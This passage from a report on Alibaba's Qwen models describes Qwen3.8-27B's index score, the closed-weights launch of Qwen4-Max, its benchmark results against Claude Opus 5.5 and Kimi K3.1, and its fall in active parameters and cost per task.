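Alongside it, Alibaba released a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. It scored 52 on the same version of the index, five points above Qwen3.7-Max, the company's flagship in May. A few months of better training more than made up for its far smaller size. Larger models may still have contributed to its score, because developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones, as Alibaba did for the smaller Qwen3 models.

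Alibaba returned to closed weights with Qwen4-Max on 16 November. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that it also has 2.4 trillion parameters. On coding tests, it beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 75.7 to 74.2 on DeepSWE v1.1, but its 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was well below the 59.6 of Claude Opus 5.5 and the 67.2 of Kimi K3.1. Alibaba's models were still relatively weak at long command-line tasks, as Qwen3-Max-Thinking had been in January.

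The total number of parameters did not grow between Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max, and the number of active parameters fell from 95 billion to a reported 71 billion. On one of Alibaba's internal tests of office work, the average cost per task dropped from $4.43 to $1.67.
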